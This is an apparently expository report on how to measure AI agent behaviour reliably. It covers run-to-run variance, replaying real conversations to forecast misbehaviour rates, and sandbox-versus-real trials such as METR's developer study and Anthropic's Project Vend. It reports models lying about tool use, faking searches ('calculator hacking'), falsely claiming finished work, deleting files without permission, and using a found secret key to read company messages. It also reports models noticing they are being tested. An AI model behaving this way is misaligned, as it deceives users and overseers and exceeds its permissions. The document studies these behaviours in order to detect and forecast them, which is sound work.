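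Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the example with five servers, *n* is 10 and ρ is 0.34, so the variance is about four times as large as it would be with 50 unrelated tasks. *GYROval* also warns that the usual formulas tend to underestimate the error when there are few groups, and cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum. Very few agent tests have 50 separate environments.

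### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between reruns on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words), running each combination ten times, for 60,000 task runs in all. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

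Even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory give the same output every time, rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences. The scores varied about as much as before. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

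With the typical variation found between runs, a tester would need about 9 complete runs of the benchmark per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These runs all use the same 500 tasks, so even 36 would not show that the improvement extends to other programming work.

A developer testing agents on a single task may need many more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each paired with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the range of the six averages. Comparing two pairings on three runs each would have favoured the weaker one 28 to 44 per cent of the time, and a reliable comparison of the agents would have taken roughly 39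 to 113 runs each.

Large differences between agents take fewer repeated runs to establish. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on each task. Each agent's scores had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 3.9 points across the three rounds, while the agents' averages ranged from 12 to 36 per cent. The same two agents came first and second every time, and the same one came last.

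Hurlbert's advice to mix treatments also applies to the timing of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared a smaller model with a larger one, but ran the larger one a day later and on different machines. Both models came from a hosted service that could change at any time. The larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors, but a change in the service could have contributed to it, because each model ran in only one period. Nothing suggests that the service did change. *Contain, Conform, Compare* avoided the problem by putting its baseline agent in the same job queue as the agents it tested.

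### Memory limits, time limits and providers

The computers that run a test can shift every score at once. Gupta and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2 with and without its official memory and time limits.

| Model | Score with limits (%) | Score without limits (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
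| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

The limits affected some models much more than others, so the choice of limits can change a ranking. GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 6 points with the limits and trailed it by 1 point without them, although part of that swing may be chance. More runs would not remove error caused by the limits, because every run in a column has the same ones.

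*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that results depend on which provider handles a request to the model, and that its evaluation framework recorded some infrastructure failures as wrong answers. A tester can report such failures separately, or repeat the affected runs if the failure was unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

Benchmark designers have started to remove some of these limits. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. This makes scores easier to compare. But an agent deployed on a small machine may run out of memory, and a test with ample memory does not measure that risk.

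### Varying the environment on purpose

Standardising a test reduces random variation, so the test can detect smaller differences. But Hurlbert objects to calling an experiment on inbred mice at a steady 25°C "better controlled" than one on wild mice in a field, because steady conditions do not make its conclusions more valid. They can also make results harder to reproduce elsewhere. For example, two laboratories studying pondweed could each hold the rate of water exchange steady at a different value, repeat their own findings reliably and still contradict each other. That may be why the studies described earlier disagreed, but the evidence is indirect, since those studies may have differed in other ways.

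Suppose agent B is better than agent A by 3 percentage points on average, but its advantage varies between environments with a standard deviation of 5 points. If that variation follows a normal distribution, A is better in about 27 per cent of environments. In a test that used only one of those, extra runs would tend to make a tester more confident that A is better overall, which is wrong. If the test used nine randomly chosen environments, B's average advantage would have a standard deviation of 5/√9, or 1.7 points, and the chance of the wrong conclusion would fall to about 4 per cent, given enough runs in each environment.

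*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark with many tasks may still amount to a single run if the agent attempts each task once under one set of surrounding conditions. In the flight-delay experiment, for example, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original program when tested on flights from a later year. All 312 runs had used data from the same two years, so more runs on those data could not have revealed the loss.

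Testers can vary the environment and still measure the difference between two agents if they run both agents in every environment, compare them within each one, and average the differences. Any difficulty that affects both agents equally then cancels out. Ecologists use the same design, called blocking, when they put both treatments in each part of a field. The variations should cover the range expected in deployment, such as different folder layouts, memory limits and wordings of the request. Nine servers generated from one template may be so alike that they provide little more information than a single server.

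A varied test also makes it harder to find out why an agent failed, but the tester can record the settings of every run and recreate any run later. If the agent deletes protected files on the seventh server, the tester can run that server twenty more times, changing one detail at a time, to look for the cause. Those twenty runs still count as one server in the estimate of how often the agent fails across servers.

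## Predicting behaviour by replaying real use

The formulas for precision assume that a test's tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Test designers rarely have such a sample, because they usually write the tasks themselves. But a company with an earlier model in use has records of real conversations. It can replay them with a new model before release and count how often it misbehaves.

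Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with the rates measured after release.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for hotels near a conference, received three suggestions, and then asked which was cheapest with tax. The researchers draw that second question at random from recent traffic. They keep the conversation through that question and delete GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it. GPT-5.4, not yet released, then answers the question in an environment similar to ChatGPT's.

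An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind on the list, the researchers write and then freeze instructions for a grader, another language model. The grader might check, for example, whether the model reported a tool result it had invented. The share of answers it flags is the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader checks a sample of the model's real answers to measure the actual rate.

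If *r*(X→Y) is the rate when model X answers in conversations recorded with model Y, and *r*(X) is the rate when X is in real use, the forecast for GPT-5.4 assumes that

*r*(5.4→5.2) ≈ *r*(5.4)

Any consistent mistake by the grader affects the rates measured in both the replay and real use, so a close match shows that the replay resembles real use, but not that either rate is correct. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated, and they warn that detecting deception often depends on whether the model's written reasoning reveals its intent.

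The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving disallowed content such as harassment and 9 involving misaligned conduct such as claiming to have finished work that was not done. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Its forecasts may not hold for the excluded conversations.

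### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses adversarial prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with replay on nine kinds of content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the adversarial prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

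Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong each time. Excluding extremist content, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. Replay's advantage is limited to larger changes, and much of it comes from detecting a behaviour that the prompts no longer triggered.

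Replay also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. This error is more informative than the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

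| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had predicted in advance that replay would beat the assumption of no change. To test this, they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real answers and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

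−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. Replay had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the test did not support the prediction. Three behaviours largely decided the result. Replay did much better on lying about tools, worse by about the same amount on fabricated facts, and worse by a larger amount on calculator hacking. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have had almost the same average.

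For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay had a lower error than an assumption of no change. A developer cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much, but replay can warn of increases that an assumption of no change would miss. For example, lying about tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay predicted an increase.

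The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Replay underestimated the rate 21-fold, so a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it tripled. Replay was more useful for discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking had appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. They did this analysis afterwards, and it covers one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

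The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April, the day before they looked at the results, they registered a new set. They later found two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and each correction reduced replay's advantage. In the corrected analysis, replay's rate estimates were better than those from adversarial prompts (*p* = 0.047), but for the forecasts made before release the *p*-value was 0.13. The evidence that replay estimates rates better is therefore weaker than the results on direction would suggest.

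Changing the method after making a forecast can make it impossible to check the forecast. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay system had changed too much. Keeping the old measuring procedure until the check is complete would avoid this.

### Separating a poor simulation from changed use

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rate, beyond chance, came from the replay environment. The full error is a product:

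*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the effect of using older conversations, and the second is the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel. If older conversations halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

Differences between the replay and live environments were the main source of the largest errors. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated answers through different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools that depend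 on the outside world, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

An ecologist can make the same comparison by filling a tank from a lake, changing nothing, and checking whether the tank keeps behaving like the lake. A developer can do so before each release by replaying the current model's own traffic. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error from the environment was again a factor of 1.5.

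Older conversations were a smaller source of error. Rates often varied more from week to week during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, which suggests sampling only the most recent traffic. But OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those months, which may have caused some of the variation.

### Replaying an agent's work

Many chat answers depend on little beyond the conversation, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and servers. If a new model continues a recorded session, its tool calls need responses. Rebuilding every outside system as it was during the original session is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

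*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a compromise that Nubank, a digital bank, uses to test customer-service agents. Tools that only look up information may stay live, while tools that change something return made-up replies in the right format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has exposed failed tool calls. But the method does not test delays, lasting changes or side effects.

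Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 took over for the last turn, while another copy of GPT-5.4 used four aids to write the tool outputs.

| Aid given to the tool simulator | What it makes possible | Where it stops helping |
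|---|---|---|
| The original session | Identical calls get identical replies, including temporary failures | The new model takes a different path |
| The code as it was at the time, in a container | The simulator can run commands and return the real output | The command needs a network or another system |
| A database of past tool calls and replies | Replies have a typical form and content | The details of this case are unusual |
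| Read-only access to network services | The simulator can look up what a call would have returned | The call would have changed something |

Realism was measured by giving a judge model the real and simulated endings of a session and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and their benefits added up.

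The 49.5 per cent figure comes from one judge, and the researchers had alternated between tuning its instructions and the simulator's. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original sessions, which came from several models.

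An average realism score can also hide problems in the cases that matter most. The simulator has the least to copy from the recorded session when the new model does something the old one didn't. Suppose the old agent freed up disk space by compressing logs, and the new one asks a backup server to erase its oldest copies. The session doesn't show whether the server would have refused, so the simulator has to make up a response, which may determine whether the run ends in a harmless error or a serious loss. A tester could check for this by measuring realism separately for the runs that depart furthest from the original.

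There is some evidence that agent replay predicts real changes in behaviour. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions (those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to) than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Replay predicted that GPT-6 Astra would behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 sessions, and its monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's at severity 3 or above. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Both models worked with the same kind of simulated tools, so shared errors cancel out. In one flagged session, the user had asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found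 a running service's secret key and used it to read the company's messages without asking. GPT-6 Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had fewer flags in total.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of *N* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

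If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one (*Np* = 0.1). If the audit detects only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 5 per cent. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily.

A sample needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure, which is 30 million in this case. Seeing one failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate. OpenAI says the practical limit of its method is behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. Grading errors add to the difficulty, because a grader that wrongly flags one answer in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms in a sample of 1 million, which would probably contain no real failures.

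Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs only when an agent has permission to delete backups, which is true of one conversation in a thousand, and that it occurs in one in 10,000 of those conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures. Multiplying that failure rate by one in a thousand gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. The calculation works only if the tester knows which situations are risky and how common they are, so it would miss failures in situations that nobody suspected.

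A tester can also start the replay at the exact moment of risk. According to *Claude Code*, an outside summary, researchers took real internal sessions in which Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview, had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session just before the destructive action and had the same two models continue from there. This shows how a model behaves at a known point of danger, but not how often it would reach that point, since it might take a safer route earlier.

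When no recorded session contains the temptation a tester wants to study, the tester can add it to the end of a real session. For example, the tester can keep the session's files and history and add a request to free up disk space when the largest folder is one the agent must not delete. This keeps the setting real and lets the tester control the final step. But the added request may fit the session badly, which could reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and the resulting failure rate applies only to sessions that contain such a request.

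In these designs, the model often continues from actions it did not take. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a history of misaligned actions and either continues them or admits to them. The researchers also check whether the model notices that the history is not its own. If it does, good behaviour in the test may not carry over to cases where the model itself started the misbehaviour.

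### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot use private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the results with private data.

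WildChat gave less accurate predictions than recent private traffic but was still useful. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although they were at least a year older than the behaviour.

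Outside researchers also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge from the answer alone, roughly tripled.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for all misaligned conduct unless they calculated the two figures differently, so the finding that errors were larger for these behaviours is more reliable than the reported size of the difference. Larger errors are to be expected, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two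 user messages, and few resembled an agent's work.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything misaligned in their answers to WildChat users. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, an auditing tool that stages high-stakes scenes, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. The researchers do not know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal something general about a model's safety or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily, rather than sabotage or deception.

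Public records of agents' work now exist too. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions from public software projects, with every tool call and its result, but nearly all come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. *AgentLogs* points out that SWE-chat's collection method favours successful sessions, so a replay based on SWE-chat might include too few of the difficult moments in which agents misbehave. Nobody appears to have checked forecasts from either collection against private agent traffic, as Sheahan and Carroll did for chat.

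Small private collections have a different weakness, which is that few people contribute to them. Ahlqvist and colleagues restaged 50 coding sessions, drawn from about 3,000 that four research fellows had donated. Sessions from one person tend to be alike, so for questions about users in general, the sample is closer to four independent observations than to 50.

### Uses that are not in the record

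OpenAI replays only one answer per conversation because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. The replay therefore ends before the user can react. A model that flatters users might draw them into longer, more personal conversations where other problems appear, but a single replayed answer would show the flattery and miss those later problems.

Users also change what they ask for once they learn what a new model can do. The overall rate of misbehaviour is an average over kinds of use:

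overall rate = Σ (share of use × rate for that use)

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of long unsupervised jobs and 0.1 per cent of everything else. If long jobs make up 1 per cent of the recorded sessions, the forecast is about 0.12 per cent. If people then give a more capable agent more long jobs, raising their share to 20 per cent, the real rate will be 0.48 per cent. The forecast would be wrong by a factor of four even if every session were replayed perfectly.

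Changes in how people used the model caused prediction errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was a modest step from its predecessor and was offered in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. A tester who expects long jobs to become more common can give them more weight if the records contain some. If the old model could not do such jobs at all, there is nothing to reweight, and the tester has to invent the tasks or observe people using the new model.

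## Trials in real use and fair comparison with the sandbox

A trial in real use can reveal requests that aren't in any record and show where a sandbox result was wrong. But a trial usually differs from the sandbox in many ways besides realism, any of which could explain a different result. Ecologists had the same problem when they compared tadpoles in tanks with those in ponds.

### Tadpoles in tanks and ponds

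In 2002 the ecologist David Skelly compared two common ways of studying competition among spring peeper and wood frog tadpoles. He put some tadpoles in outdoor cattle tanks (mesocosms) and others in mesh enclosures inside natural ponds. Crowding affected competition in the tanks but had no detectable effect in the enclosures. The enclosures also came closer to predicting the size of wild wood frog tadpoles, so Skelly concluded that they were more realistic.

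In *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength*, Chalcraft, Binckley and Resetarits (2005) replied that the tanks and enclosures had differed in too many other ways. The tanks held well water, hardwood leaves and rabbit food, while the enclosures held pond water and pond litter. The tanks stood in the open under shade cloth, and trees partly shaded the ponds. The ponds had also filled earlier, which could have changed the algae and zooplankton in them. Skelly could have avoided most of these differences by filling the tanks with pond water and pond litter on matching dates.

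His standard of realism was not independent either, because the wild tadpoles came from the same ponds as the enclosures. This gave the enclosures an advantage that might not extend to other ponds. Chalcraft and colleagues would have compared both experiments with a separate set of ponds.

The comparison also mixed two kinds of density. The predictions used the number of tadpoles at the start of the experiment, but the critics argued that the wild density, about 44 per square metre, was measured after many had died. If a fraction *s* had survived by then, the starting density was 44/*s*. The two experiments predict the wild tadpoles' size equally well at a starting density of about 91, which means survival of 44/91, or 48 per cent. If fewer survived, the tank experiment predicts it better. The critics cite field estimates of at most 8 per cent, but those measure survival from the egg, and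 nobody outside the study knew when Skelly had measured the density. Their argument makes his conclusion unreliable but doesn't show that the tanks were more realistic.

Wide error bars also made the enclosures' predictions more likely to include the wild value. If wild tadpoles weigh 0.50 grams, a prediction of 0.40 ± 0.15 includes that weight, while a prediction of 0.46 ± 0.03 misses it despite being closer. In Skelly's data, the interval for the effect of crowding was at least twice as wide in the enclosures as in the tanks, which also makes the absence of a detectable effect in the enclosures less informative.

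Finally, crowded and uncrowded enclosures shared the same ponds. A 1-gram snail can release enough of a chemical signal to affect animals in 250,000 litres of water, the volume of a 500-square-metre pond half a metre deep. If tadpoles' signals spread as far, signals from the crowded enclosures could have slowed growth in the uncrowded ones, hiding the effect of crowding.

Skelly (2005), in *Experimental Venue and Estimation of Interaction Strength*, answered that much of the critique was a disagreement about which hypothesis he had tested. This defence is reasonable if he wanted to know whether tanks and enclosures, set up in the usual ways, lead ecologists to different conclusions, because the usual water and litter are then part of the comparison. The defence does not help if the aim is to find out why the results differ. The objections about the wild tadpoles and the error bars apply in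 both cases.

Each objection suggests a check for comparing an agent's results in a sandbox with its results in real use.

| Problem in the tadpole comparison | Check for agents |
|---|---|
| Water, litter, shade and dates differed along with the setting | List all differences in model, harness, instructions, tasks, users and dates, and match those that need not differ |
| The wild tadpoles came from the enclosures' own ponds | Judge both settings by cases that neither was built from |
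| The experiments used starting densities and the field count probably a later one | Measure the same outcome at the same point in the task |
| Wide error bars made a match more likely | Report the size of the error and its uncertainty, not just whether the ranges overlap |
| Crowded and uncrowded enclosures shared a pond | Check whether cases under different conditions can affect one another |

### Artifacts of field experiments

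Moving an experiment outdoors does not remove all artifacts. To predict how plants will respond to climate change, ecologists heat plots of natural vegetation and record when the plants flower and come into leaf. In 2012, ecologists compared such experiments with long-term observations, using data on 1,634 plant species across four continents. The experiments underpredicted how much earlier plants flowered with each degree of warming by a factor of 8.5, and how much earlier they came into leaf by a factor of four. Neither the length of the experiments nor the amount of warming seemed to explain the mismatch.

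The observations may have reflected changes other than temperature. But the heating equipment may also have shaded the plots and dried the soil, which would weaken the plants' response. Ettinger, Chuine and colleagues (2019), in *How do climate change experiments alter plot-scale climate?*, examined daily measurements from 15 earlier and later experiments. For each degree of intended warming, the daily minimum temperature rose by 0.81°C and the daily maximum by only 0.48°C. The equipment often changed conditions in a plot even when the heat was off. In five of the experiments, accounting for drier soil tripled the estimated effect of temperature on when buds opened.

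A threefold correction would remove most of a fourfold gap, which suggests that the artifact is large enough to matter. This is only a rough indication, because the two analyses covered different sets of experiments.

A trial of an agent can add things that ordinary use lacks, such as recording software, a consent form or a person who must approve each payment. To measure the effect of these additions, a tester could have some participants work with the recording and approval steps but without the new agent, and compare them with people outside the trial. Ecologists can similarly measure the effect of a heater's frame by installing the heater and leaving it switched off.

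### Developers with and without AI tools

Coding benchmarks usually measure whether an agent can finish a task alone, so they leave out the person who writes the request, waits for the agent and checks its work. METR's 2025 trial included that person. According to Fortune, METR enlisted 16 software developers, who expected AI to speed them up. They chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

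The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Random assignment makes the comparison between tasks with and without AI a fair one. Comparing the trial with a benchmark is less fair, because the trial measured people's time and a benchmark measures an agent's success. Benchmark tasks also have less demanding standards, as the maintainers' judgements of code showed. The benchmark scores could therefore be correct, but the trial showed that an agent able to complete many tasks could still slow down an expert, and that users could misjudge the effect by 39 percentage points.

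The tools of early 2025 are now obsolete. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the following changes in the time developers took when they could use AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
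| Original developers who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

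Randomising the submitted tasks cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose AI saves 5 per cent of the time on 80 tasks and 60 per cent on another 20 of the same length. The average saving is 16 per cent, but if developers withhold those 20 tasks, the trial will measure 5 per cent. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

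Time had also become harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so an hour of waiting for one task might be an hour of work on another. What happened in one task could therefore affect the measurement of another.

METR has since tried a design that gives up some realism to avoid these problems. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Claude models. Those with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant had AI, and none could withhold a task. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it does not show how much time AI saves developers overall.

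Observing whole companies can reveal effects that trials of individual tasks miss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

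For example, suppose a firm's developers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If AI doubles the number of changes written, output rises only to 110. If each review also takes 10 per cent longer, the reviewers can handle only 100, and output does not rise. Because the firms chose when to adopt the tools, other changes that happened at the same time are more likely to have affected this study's results than those of METR's trial. But the study includes the reviewers, whose extra work would not appear in the time a developer records for a task.

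### A real shop and a simulated one

Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, developed Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It then worked with Anthropic on a real version. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

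The shop lost money. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

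IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), a vendor's overview, reports that some models build up substantial net worth over Vending-Bench's simulated year. A profit in the simulation and a loss in the office do not establish that the simulation is too easy, because the durations differ and the models may too. The office customers were also unusual, since they worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so a month in a different office might have been easier.

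The real shop was also partly simulated. The agent dealt with real customers but not with real suppliers, because Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the business improved. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had made many changes at the same time. It used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, gave Claudius better tools and instructions, and added a second agent as chief executive and a third to make merchandise. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic believes that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering was among the most useful changes, but the trial could not separate its effect from the effects of the others.

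After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Counting only discounts would have hidden this lost revenue. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

The trial was most useful for exposing situations that a designer would be unlikely to include in a simulation. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* run their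 own tests, partly because its staff had lost interest in tricking the agent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

For a fairer comparison, the tester would give one model the same tools, instructions and starting balance in both the real and the simulated shop. If the real shop still earned less, the tester could replay its customers' messages in the simulation, at least until the agent's answers differed from those it had given in the real shop. If the simulated profit then fell, that would suggest the original simulation had lacked demanding customers.

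### A simulated home and a real one

The best-matched of these comparisons is *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same household-lighting scenarios in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with a camera pointed at the lights. In 240 of these trials, a fixed script issued identical commands in both settings and checked the result after the same delay. All 240 passed in the simulator, but the results in the real home depended on what the researchers checked.

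| Check in the real home | Failures out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Completion, as reported when the command returned | 240 |
| The light's state, as reported by the software after the set delay | 20 |
| The light itself, as seen by the camera after the set delay | 42 |
| The final state, once everything had settled | 0 |

The researchers call a simulated pass followed by a real failure a false clearance. Its rate is

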